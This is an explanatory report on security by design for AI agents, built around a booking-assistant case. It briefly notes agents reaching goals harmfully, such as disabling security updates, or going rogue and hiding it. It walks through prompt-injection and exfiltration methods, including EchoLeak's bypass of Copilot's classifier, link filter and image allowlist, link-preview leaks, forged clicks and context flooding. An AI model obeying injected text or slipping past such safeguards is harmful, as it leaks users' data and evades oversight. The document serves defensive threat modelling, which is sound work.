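# Security by design for AI agents: threat modelling, attack-surface analysis, data protection and testing before release

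## AI agents, their weaknesses and the secure development lifecycle

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools with little human direction. The language model, the kind of program behind any chatbot, takes in text and produces a likely continuation. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending email, querying a database or running a command. A chatbot that goes wrong produces bad text, but an agent that goes wrong may also email that text to every customer or delete the customer list. Before release, the team building an agent therefore has to ask what it could do through misuse or by mistake.

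*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case that involves most of the difficulties of securing an agent. A solo developer runs an online booking platform with the help of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The agent reads and answers customers' email. It can also run commands on the developer's workstation, browse the web, keep notes from one session to the next, and query the live database that holds every customer, booking and invoice. These are all ordinary OpenClaw features except email, which uses a community plugin.

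### One request through the loop

Suppose a customer writes to ask whether a Friday booking can move to Saturday, and the developer types "answer the new support mail". The agent then runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the environment and, at the end, the developer's message. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the developer or a request for a tool call. Here the model requests a call to fetch the unread mail. The harness, not the model, runs the function, adds the customer's email to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model then requests calls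 to look up the booking, change it and send a reply, one at a time, and the harness runs each call and appends the result. The turn ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead ("Moved to Saturday, customer informed").

By then the developer's instruction, the customer's email and several database rows all sit in one long text. The harness labels the parts; OpenAI's interface, for example, gives each message the role of system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority. But a label only indicates how much weight a passage ought to carry, and nothing in the loop forces the model to give it that weight.

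The prompt also has a maximum length, the context window. When a long job nearly fills it, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, warn that cutting or summarising the history can remove a safety instruction given at the start of the conversation, and that an attacker can cause this deliberately by adding a lot of harmless chatter.

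### Memory, retrieval, connectors and sub-agents

The growing prompt is the agent's short-term memory. Long-term memory is a separate store of rules, facts and past events that the agent can consult in later sessions. Retrieval is similar, but the harness searches documents, such as the platform's refund policy, and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt.

A connector links the agent to an outside service such as a mailbox or calendar. Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a separate program, an MCP server, offers tools to an agent. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach. Bolin points out that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own limits. An MCP server can also change its list of tools during a conversation.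 Some agents start sub-agents, which each do part of a job and report back.

Each of these additions is useful, but each gives someone else's text another way into the prompt. Wibowo and Polyzos take it as a general principle that new capability enlarges the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can influence a system or take something out of it. Memory is the least obvious case. A false "fact" stored from an email in March can still affect a reply in June, long after everyone has forgotten the email.

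### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker needs no login or access to the agent. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve the application. Any customer of the booking platform could try the same thing by writing to support.

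David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn security staff against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, a similar problem in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine can never treat the text as a command. A language model doesn't separate instructions from other text in this way. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them.

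Agents sometimes need to act on instructions they find in data, a difficulty that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats as an open research question. An email saying "Please move my booking to Saturday" contains an instruction from an outsider, and carrying it out is the assistant's job. A rule that the agent must ignore every instruction in an email would make it useless, and a subtler rule needs some way to recognise which requests are legitimate. The paper describes most current attempts to separate instructions from data as best-effort heuristics.

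In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether role labels help by examining the internal activity of several models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for each role, then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. But when the researchers ran it on injected text, its output matched the role that the text imitated, not the role on the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

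The same experiments show both the progress and the limits of training. When a web page contained a plain fake command, most of the models, all of them OpenAI releases from 2025, failed in 0 to 2% of attempts, while one small open model failed in 26%. Text that better imitated a trusted source raised the failure rate to between 56% and 70% for every model. Newer models may well resist that particular trick, but a low failure rate against familiar attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist unfamiliar ones.

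Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that there is a limit here which better training cannot remove. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the word "answer" becomes the same numbers whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. Imagine the best possible detector, which sees such numbers and guesses whether they came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally common, its error rate is

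P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when both sources produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 when the two distributions never overlap. At TV = 0.98 the detector errs once in a hundred guesses. It never errs only at TV = 1, and a shared vocabulary rules that out at the model's input. Deeper in the model, where a token's numbers also reflect its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it, which is probably the softest point in the argument. They add that a finite amount of training cannot cover the endless ways of encoding the same message.

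The proof applies where trusted and untrusted text pass through the same computation and that computation also decides which tools to call, but not where a separate program outside the model decides whether a call may go ahead. It also does not establish the actual failure rate, which could be one in ten or one in a million. Filters, training and clear marking of outside content can therefore make successful injection rarer, but a team should still plan for some attempts to succeed. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of injection as high for the booking assistant even after they add other controls, because its job is to read customer email.

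### The confused deputy

The harm from a successful injection depends on the access the agent holds. Security engineers call the underlying problem the "confused deputy", after a story Hardy told in 1988. *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing file.

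A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. In Hardy's example, a compiler drew authority from both its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to keep the two apart. Its code was correct until someone granted it that licence. Hardy proposed using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it, so that the compiler could write debugging output only with the user's own rights.

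The booking assistant is this sort of deputy because it has access to all customers' records and reads messages from customers, who have no right to see each other's records. David C thinks a language model is a worse case than the compiler, because programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, while a model remains "inherently confusable". On this view, a team should estimate the damage as if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly. If the remaining risk is too high for the system, a language model may be a poor choice for it.

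### The secure development lifecycle

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) defines security by design as planning and writing software so that it protects itself and its information and resists attack. Its companion principle, security by default, is that a product should ship with the fewest privileges it can work with and with rarely used features switched off, because some flaws will survive. A secure development lifecycle (SDL) makes these principles routine by adding security tasks and checkpoints to every phase of a project, from requirements to support after release.

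Two worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft products in 2001, and in January 2002 Bill Gates sent all staff a memo that put security first, as Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) recounts. Product teams then went through "security pushes", concentrated rounds of threat modelling, code review and testing. Microsoft made the resulting lifecycle integral to its development process in 2004. Early results looked good, with the web server in Windows Server 2003 needing one security bulletin in two years. But the samples were small and came from Microsoft's own staff, and Lipner and Howard called conclusive claims premature.

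Microsoft's security team ranked threat modelling as the most valuable part of the process. It had much less confidence that penetration testing, in which testers attack the nearly finished product, would make the product secure. Lipner and Howard argue that if penetration testing finds many flaws, the earlier work has failed, and the team should return to that work instead of only patching the flaws.

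In February 2026 Microsoft announced an extension, SDL for AI. The company's reasoning is that conventional software has clear trust boundaries, lines where data or control passes between parties trusted to different degrees, and that AI systems collapse them by feeding prompts, plugins, retrieved documents and memory into one place. The extension adds six areas of work:

- threat modelling for AI
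- observability, meaning the ability to see what the system is doing
- protection of memory
- identities and role-based permissions for agents
- a process for publishing models
- mechanisms for shutting a system down

The announcement gives few details about method and says practical guidance on each area will come later. It acknowledges that model updates and new tools now arrive faster than traditional reviews can handle.

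### What six cyber agencies advise

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued more detailed advice in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which sorts the risks into five kinds.

Privilege risks come from agents with more access than they need. In the agencies' example, a procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made the approvals. Design and configuration risks come from poor set-up, such as checking permissions only at start-up. Behaviour risks include an agent reaching its goal in an unwanted way, such as disabling security updates to avoid restarts, and an attacker manipulating an agent. Structural risks come from the connections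 between agents, tools and outside components, through which one failure can spread. Accountability risks appear afterwards, when several agents contributed to a wrong payment and nobody can establish which step caused it. The categories overlap, as the procurement example shows, so they are more useful for prompting discussion than for classifying risks.

The agencies group their recommendations into four stages. Design covers oversight, agent identities and layered defences. Development covers testing, input handling and the management of third-party components. Deployment covers threat modelling, for which the agencies point to catalogues such as OWASP's list of agent risks, and a gradual increase in autonomy. Operation covers monitoring, human approval for high-impact actions and strict control of privileges. Microsoft's lifecycle places threat modelling earlier, in the design phase.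 The later placement makes sense for an organisation that buys an agent and first encounters it at deployment, but a team that builds its own has no reason to wait until then.

The agencies tell organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent or could be dropped.

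Companies have not limited their use of agents accordingly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), based on McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures don't measure how sensitive the agents' tasks are. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey in which 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said that they already let some changes go into live systems on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The 19-point drop may be due as much to a different mix of respondents as to a change in attitudes, and the figures combine current practice with plans.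 Still, it is hard to describe changes to live systems without human review as low-risk.

The booking assistant also fails the agencies' test, because it handles personal data and can write to the database the business runs on. A developer who took the advice literally would not connect the assistant. If the developer connects it anyway, much of the work before release is reducing the agent's task and access until it is feasible to follow the advice.

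### The checks in working order

Each check relies on what earlier ones produced, and a serious finding at any point sends the team back up the list.

1. Map the attack surface: everything the agent reads, every tool it can call, every route by which data can leave. The threat model starts from this map.
2. Model the threats by working out who or what could cause which harm, and by what path. This yields a ranked list of harms for the designers to work down.
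3. Limit what the agent can do, so that a hijacked or mistaken agent causes little damage. What remains is a definite set of tools and permissions, and so a definite set of parts to vet.
4. Vet third-party tools, skills and models. The team ends up with an inventory of approved parts, through which it can trace personal data.
5. Verify data protection along those paths, including memory and logs. Every safeguard the team relies on here becomes a target for the testers.
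6. Test the agent against attackers. The results show which defences held and how often the others failed.
7. Test failure and recovery with no attacker present, from wrong answers to outages. Both sets of test results feed the next assessment.
8. Assess the effects on people, including those who never use the agent. This puts names to the groups who would bear the remaining risk.
9. Decide on release, with all the earlier findings on the table and a named person answerable for the decision.

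## Mapping the attack surface

A map of the attack surface consists of a diagram of the agent and a table of everything it can read, reach and do. A team builds it in four steps:

1. List the components (the model, the harness, every tool, store and connector) and the assets, meaning the things worth protecting.
2. Draw a data flow diagram, with boxes for programs, stores and outside parties, arrows for the data that moves between them, and a line wherever an arrow crosses a trust boundary.
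3. Mark every untrusted input, private data store, action with side effects and outward channel. An untrusted input is any content that someone other than the agent's operator or authorised user can write or alter. An outward channel is any route by which the agent can send data beyond the trust boundary.
4. Record where each tool runs, which account it uses and what that account may do.

Van hamme and colleagues work from architecture documents, source code and configuration files. The configuration is easy to overlook, but it often determines what an agent can do. OpenClaw, for example, ships with its sandbox off.

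### The booking assistant's parts and assets

In the case study, OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs on the developer's workstation and passes messages between Telegram, the mailbox, the model and the tools. The model, Claude, runs on Anthropic's servers, so every prompt leaves the workstation, along with any customer details in it. The working folder holds the platform's source code, its deployment scripts and a file with the password to the live database. The assistant has no separate database tool, so it uses that password to run queries through the shell, which also runs every other command.

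Van hamme and colleagues list seven assets:

- API credentials, the keys to the model and other outside services
- the messaging accounts
- the workspace files
- the conversation history and long-term memory
- the agent application itself, including its security settings
- the production database, which also serves the website, the payment system and the reporting dashboard
- the platform's end users

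The end users are on the list because the assistant writes to them in the developer's name. An attacker who controls the assistant can write to them from an address they trust and ask for their passwords. A developer who listed only files and accounts would miss this risk.

The obvious trust boundary is between the workstation and the internet. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) add two more: one between the agent's core program and the resources the model can reach directly, and one between the agent and the host computer's files. None of these boundaries separates a customer's email from the developer's instructions, which share one prompt in all four agents they examined, including OpenClaw. In *SoK*, Dehghantanha (2026) recommends treating the model as an untrusted writer of code and checking its output before anything runs. The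 diagram therefore needs another boundary between the model and its tools.

With the marks from step 3 and the permissions from step 4, the table for the assistant looks like this:

| Part | Untrusted text it brings in | Private data it reaches | Side effects and outward channels | Where it runs, and with what authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email plugin | Customers' messages and attachments | Support mailbox | Sends mail to any address | Gateway host; the developer's mail account |
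| Telegram | Messages from outsiders, if the gateway accepts them | The conversation | Sends messages with links and images | Gateway host; the bot's account |
| Browser | Web pages | Any site where it is logged in | Submits forms, requests any address | Gateway host, unless the developer sandboxes it |
| Shell | Output of commands | Database, workspace, credentials | Changes records, runs programs, opens network connections | Sandbox, if on; a database password with full write access |
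| File tools | Files from outside | Workspace | Change and create files | Sandbox, if on |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | Past conversations | Writes new notes | Files on the workstation |

### Why the sandbox does not contain the data

If the developer turns the sandbox on and cuts off its network access, the shell can no longer upload a file to a stranger's server. Customer records can still leave by other routes, as the last column of the table shows. OpenClaw's *What gets sandboxed* lists the shell and file tools as running inside the sandbox, with the browser as an option. The gateway and the tool that sends messages always stay outside.

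A hijacked assistant could therefore query the customer table from inside the sandbox. Once the result was in the prompt, the model could use the email tool to send it to the attacker. The data leaves through the prompt without any program escaping the sandbox, so Van hamme and colleagues keep the risk of customer data theft at the top of their scale even with the sandbox on. The database connection also has to stay open because the assistant needs it to do its job.

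### Counting the paths

Exfiltration, the unauthorised sending of data out of a system, needs an untrusted input to carry the attacker's instructions, a private store to take data from and an outward channel to send it through. The number of possible paths is the product of the three:

paths = inputs × stores × channels

A first draft of the assistant's map might list four inputs (customer email, Telegram messages, web pages and files from outside), three stores (the database, the workspace, and the memory with its conversation history) and three outward channels (outgoing email, network access from the shell, and Telegram replies). That gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 paths. But the browser is also an outward channel, since it can request a web address containing customer data. Adding it creates 12 more paths, one for each pairing of an input with a store, for a total of 48.

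Not every path is viable. Cutting off the shell's network removes 12 paths, and a gateway that accepts Telegram messages only from the developer removes more. The remaining paths are not equally likely, so the count is better for comparing two versions of a design than for measuring risk. The count also leaves out harm that needs no outward channel, such as a cancelled booking. To cover such harm, the team pairs each input with each action that has side effects.

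*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about growth with the example of a file reader and an email sender, which are harmless separately but can be used together to steal data. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured how common such combinations could be. They examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for three abilities: bringing in outside content, reading private data and sending data out. They confirmed 1,062 tools with at least one of these abilities in an exploitable form, and 1,043 of those had exactly one. Only two servers offered all three. A team that reviewed each server separately would therefore find hardly any complete attack paths, even if the servers it had connected formed several together.

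Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains of tools, nine of them from different servers, and attacked each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. Success ranged from none in ten to eight in ten, so paths on the map may vary widely in how hard they are to exploit. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but the paths exist whichever model the team installs. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) reports a similar pattern for skills, which are packaged instructions that extend an agent. It identifies 33,708 candidate pairs in which one skill could read files and the other could reach the network, though neither could do both.

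A large catalogue of tools also gives a team more chances to make a mistake. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) studied defences that rely on a written policy for each source of data, where one wrong policy can open a path however many others are right. If each policy has an 8% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one error among *M* policies is

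1 − 0.92^*M*

which is 57% for ten policies and 92% for thirty. In the paper's simulated catalogues the defence went on blocking 92% of individual attacks as the catalogues grew, while the share of catalogues with an open path rose. For 114 real tools the independence formula overstated the danger, because policies by the same author tend to be right or wrong together. A blocking rate still means little to a team that does not know how many paths the figure covers.

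### EchoLeak and the channels nobody counted

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions with material from their mailboxes, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal this material by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. The email contained instructions and covered many common office topics, so that Copilot would be likely to retrieve it. When the employee later asked about one of those topics, Copilot added the email to its prompt alongside internal documents. It then followed the instructions and put an image in its answer, with sensitive data from the prompt in the image's web address. The employee's browser requested that address to display the image, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking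 on anything.

Microsoft had three safeguards against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in an alternative format. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, and that service passed the data on.

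Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send email by itself. The outward channel was the program that displayed its answer, so an inventory of Copilot's tools would not have revealed it. A map of the attack surface therefore needs to include what each client does with the agent's output and whether any approved domain will forward a request to an unapproved one.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and knew of no attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

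A careful team could have included this channel in its attack-surface map a year before EchoLeak became public, because the general technique was already known. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that a researcher found in February 2024. It let an attacker hide inbox data in a link, but the user had to click the link. In August 2024, Willison (2024) pointed out that some chat apps fetch links automatically to show a preview. By the time EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025) had seen variants of the attack in a dozen products.

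The booking assistant has the same weakness. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw's default Telegram set-up allows link previews, so a reply to the developer can leak data as soon as it arrives. One setting turns the previews off. A firewall on the workstation would not help much, because the messaging service makes the preview request. ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, posed a similar problem for monitoring. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that the stolen inbox data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's own security tools might have recorded nothing.

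Data can also leak through channels that look even less like sending it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists logs that an attacker later reads, replies to outside requests that contain internal data, and domain name look-ups, which can carry encoded data.

Teams also miss untrusted inputs that few people would think to list, such as a mouse click. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before running one of its built-in tasks but did not check that the click came from a person, so another browser extension could forge one and make the assistant read the user's Gmail.

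### Text that stays and tools that arrive later

A diagram of a single session doesn't show text that is stored in one session and read in another. Pirch and colleagues warn that when an agent condenses a long conversation, it may save injected text to its permanent memory. In a later session, the agent then treats that text as its own note. The team should therefore record who can write to each store, directly or through the agent, as well as who can read it.

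By that test, the assistant's memory is both an untrusted input and a private store. The booking database is too, because customers type their own names into it. Counting both as inputs gives the assistant six and raises the number of paths from 48 to 72, although the developer has added nothing to the system.

OpenClaw and similar agents can install new skills or change their own code while they run, which can make the team's map out of date. A skill can also replace a trusted tool with another version, so that the name on the map stays the same while the program behind it changes. Pirch and colleagues recommend locking the list of tools so that nothing can alter it at run time. A team that needs more flexibility can block each new tool until someone has added it to the map and recounted the paths. This is necessary even when the tool is not malicious.

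### Published maps and what they measure

Several surveys offer general maps that a team can compare with its own. Dehghantanha numbers ten attack surfaces in the order in which an agent works, from the prompt through retrieval and tools to other agents and the supply chain. The survey also traces five typical attack paths. In one, the cross-tool pivot, an attacker uses one tool to set up an attack through another, for example by writing a file that the second tool will read. This arrangement helps a team find missing arrows on the diagram.

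Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, classifies attacks by where they occur and when they take effect. The seven layers are the model itself, planning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, outside suppliers and governance. The four time classes cover attacks that take effect immediately, later in the same session, in a future session, or after a delay unrelated to sessions, as with a trigger hidden in the model during training. The time classes would prompt the booking developer to look for delayed effects of stored text, which a component diagram does not show.

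Chu sorted 116 papers into this grid and found no published defence in seven of its 28 cells. Three of those seven contain documented attacks. One person did the sorting, and Chu does not claim that any cell's count is accurate to better than one paper. A cell without a published defence calls for caution about that kind of attack, but a defence may still exist. For a team with one agent and few suppliers, Pirch and colleagues' three boundaries are quicker to apply, and they show most directly where a program outside the model can enforce a rule.

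Some of this work also proposes ways to measure the surface. Dehghantanha defines privilege escalation distance as the smallest number of steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

PED = min dist(*u*, *p*)

where *u* ranges over the untrusted inputs and *p* over the privileged actions. In the booking assistant, a customer's email reaches the model in one step and the shell in the next, so the distance is two. A required approval between the model and the shell would make it three for that route, but the overall figure would stay at two if any other privileged tool remained without one. The metric is good at exposing such shortcuts. Its weakness is that every step counts the same, so a poor filter adds as much distance as a strong one.

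*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) proposes a fuller sum over all exposed interfaces. For each interface, it multiplies the chance of a successful exploit by the share of the system the exploit would reach and by other factors, such as how much privilege the attacker would gain. It also tracks whether exposure rises faster than capability, which can happen when one new connection opens several attack paths. But the chances come from repeated trial attacks, so a team cannot calculate the sum while it is still mapping the attack surface.

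*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the number of medium-risk and high-risk tools visible to the model at each step. Moving a booking to Saturday requires only the mailbox and the database, but the assistant also has the browser and file tools available throughout. The paper also checks that the next tool a task needs is visible, because a team could otherwise get a perfect score by hiding every tool. The count treats the shell as one tool, even though the shell can query the database, read the password file and open a network connection. A weighted version counts riskier tools more heavily, but the developer would learn more by listing each of the shell's powers separately on the map.

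## Threat modelling and scoring the risks

The map shows 72 possible paths for stealing data through the booking assistant, but not which of them are worth the developer's time. To decide that, the developer needs a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong in one system, who or what could cause it, and how. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out that older threat-modelling methods were developed for software with known code paths and predictable inputs, and that agents break many of those assumptions.

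Security engineers usually organise the work around four questions:

1. What are we building? The attack-surface map answers this.
2. What can go wrong? The team lists the harms and the ways each could come about.
3. What are we going to do about it? For each serious harm, the team removes the feature, adds a control, or accepts the risk and records who accepted it.
4. Did we do a good enough job? The team compares the model with the map to find missing paths, and later with the test results.

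Most published aids help with the second question.

### STRIDE, OWASP, ATLAS and MAESTRO

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, starts from the data flow diagram. For each program, store, arrow and outside party, the team asks which of six things could happen:

- spoofing, such as someone writing to support in another customer's name
- tampering, such as an unauthorised change to a booking
- repudiation, where nobody can prove who ordered a refund
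- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, such as a customer's email making the assistant use the database password

STRIDE suits a team that has a diagram and wants to work through all of it, especially the ordinary software around the model. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, calls it a good starting point that doesn't cover an agent's unpredictable decisions or how several agents affect each other. In *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), the security-testing firm Bishop Fox argues that the six categories still apply, and that the problem is that an agent has no fixed role in the diagram. The booking assistant, for example, is at once a user of the database, a service to customers and a channel for their text. Bishop Fox suggests treating an agent as a potential insider threat.

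OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, starts from known risks. It released the current edition of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name the ten:

1. Agent goal hijack: injected text redirects the agent's plan, as in EchoLeak.
2. Tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
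3. Identity and privilege abuse: an attacker exploits the credentials or permissions that the agent holds.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: a third-party skill, tool or server is malicious or compromised.
5. Unexpected code execution: text that the agent reads ends up running as a command.
6. Memory and context poisoning: false or hostile text persists and affects later work.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: forged messages mislead other agents.
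8. Cascading failures: one error spreads through connected agents and automated steps.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: a confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.
10. Rogue agents: the agent departs from its purpose and may conceal the fact.

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* observes that many of these risks arise when an agent can treat untrusted content as instructions, chain tools, act under someone else's identity and carry on across sessions. The booking assistant can do all of this.

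The OWASP (2025) list is the best choice for a team with little time or little security experience, and OWASP describes it as a starting point. It is also useful for checking a finished threat model for gaps. But it ranks the risks for agents in general, and the seventh, insecure inter-agent communication, does not arise for a single assistant. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks are not theoretical, although they cite a named incident for only six of the ten. The four without one are identity and privilege abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures and human trust.

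MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, classifies what attackers do by tactic (their aim at one stage of an attack) and technique (their method). According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), it held 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in autumn 2025. The same release added a maturity level for each technique: feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if someone has shown it on a realistic system, and realised if attackers have used it.

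MITRE (2026) applied the catalogue to OpenClaw after four security findings in ten days. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. In another, a web page carried hidden instructions that the agent kept in its later prompts. In the resulting table, MITRE rates data theft through an agent's tools as "realised" and data destruction through them as "demonstrated".

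MITRE suggests using maturity as a stand-in for likelihood, so ATLAS suits a team that already has a list of threats and wants evidence for ranking them. But the evidence comes from other systems, and a low maturity level may only mean that few people have tried the technique. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review from September 2026, warns that a documented threat has not necessarily worked against any real agent. It kept only 22 studies, all of which had tried a concrete attack on an agent, described it adequately and published materials for repeating it.

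MAESTRO, which Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance, which cuts across the others
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other agents

The team breaks its system down into these layers and looks for threats within each, then for threats that cross between them, which is the distinctive step. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and plants false data in the agent's store, which corrupts the next update of the model. The team then assesses the risks, plans controls, and keeps monitoring after putting them in place.

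MAESTRO suits an organisation with several agents, or with different teams running the data, the infrastructure and the agents. A solo developer who rents a model from Anthropic has no control over much of the first layer, but the layers can still prompt useful questions about a small system. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis* notes that OpenClaw keeps full conversation logs on disk indefinitely unless someone sets up log rotation, and rates this as a high-severity threat.

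No single threat-modelling framework is complete. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's guidance on agents scored highest, at 65.3%, and five threats appeared in none of them. The frameworks were weakest on non-determinism, an agent's tendency to behave differently on the same input. The threats began as about 1,700 suggestions from generative AI and concern multi-agent systems, so the ranking is less informative for a single assistant. The booking developer could reasonably start with the OWASP list, apply STRIDE to the database and accounts, and look up the worst threats in ATLAS.

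### MATRA: from harms to attack trees

STRIDE, the OWASP list and ATLAS leave the team to score its own risks. MAESTRO includes a scoring step, but Huang does not explain how to arrive at a likelihood. MATRA, which Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate on the booking assistant, fills this gap in four stages: impact assessment, attack tree, likelihood and risk.

The impact assessment leaves aside how an attack would work. For each asset on the map, the team asks how badly the business would suffer from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads it), integrity (someone changes it) or availability (nobody can use it). It rates each loss low, moderate or high, with separate ratings for attacks and accidents where the harm would differ. Each serious loss becomes an impact scenario, one named harm to one asset. The booking assistant has nine:

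- theft of the API keys
- unauthorised messages to customers or contacts
- theft of source code or secrets
- poisoning of the assistant's long-term memory
- disruption of bookings and payments by heavy database queries
- theft of customer records
- weakening of security settings
- corruption of booking or invoice records
- phishing of customers through messages from the assistant

Van hamme and colleagues rate the poisoned memory moderate and the other eight high.

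Next, the team chooses the threat sources, the people or events that could cause these harms. MATRA takes its categories from the US standards institute NIST and drops any source without a credible motive or a way in. Four remain for the assistant: accidents and three kinds of attacker. A malicious customer has low capability but can write to the support address like anyone else. A competitor has moderate capability and wants the customer list or source code. An opportunistic outsider plants instructions on web pages and hopes some agent will read them.

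The team then draws an attack tree for each scenario. *ThreatForest* (2026) traces this technique to Schneier's work in 1999. The harm is at the top of the tree, with the smaller goals that lead to it below. The attacker must achieve every goal under an AND, but only one under an OR.

MATRA always splits a scenario into two objectives joined by AND. To steal customer records, the attacker must manipulate the model and get the data out. For corruption of records, the second objective is an unauthorised action, and for disruption it is excessive use of resources. Each objective is divided into techniques, and each technique into vectors joined by OR, which are the specific routes in this system. An injected instruction could arrive by customer email, on a web page or in a workspace file. Stolen data could leave by email, through an upload from the shell or in the address of an image in a Telegram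 reply. The team includes only vectors that the system's design permits.

### Why the likelihood is a minimum of maximums

MATRA gives each vector two ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector demands, so a low-capability customer is a high fit for an easy attack and a low fit for a hard one. Residual success likelihood is the chance that an attempt works despite the controls in place. A lookup table combines the two ratings into a single likelihood. With a moderate fit, for example, the likelihood is high if the chance of success is high and low if that chance is low.

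The competitor's attack on the database shows how the tables work. The competitor has moderate capability, which gives at least a moderate fit for any vector, however demanding. Van hamme and colleagues apply no control to the injection vectors in this attack, so the chance of success stays high. The likelihood of injection is therefore high with either possible fit.

The likelihood *L* of the whole scenario follows from the likelihoods *ℓ* of its vectors:

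*L* = min over required objectives (max over that objective's vectors *ℓ*)

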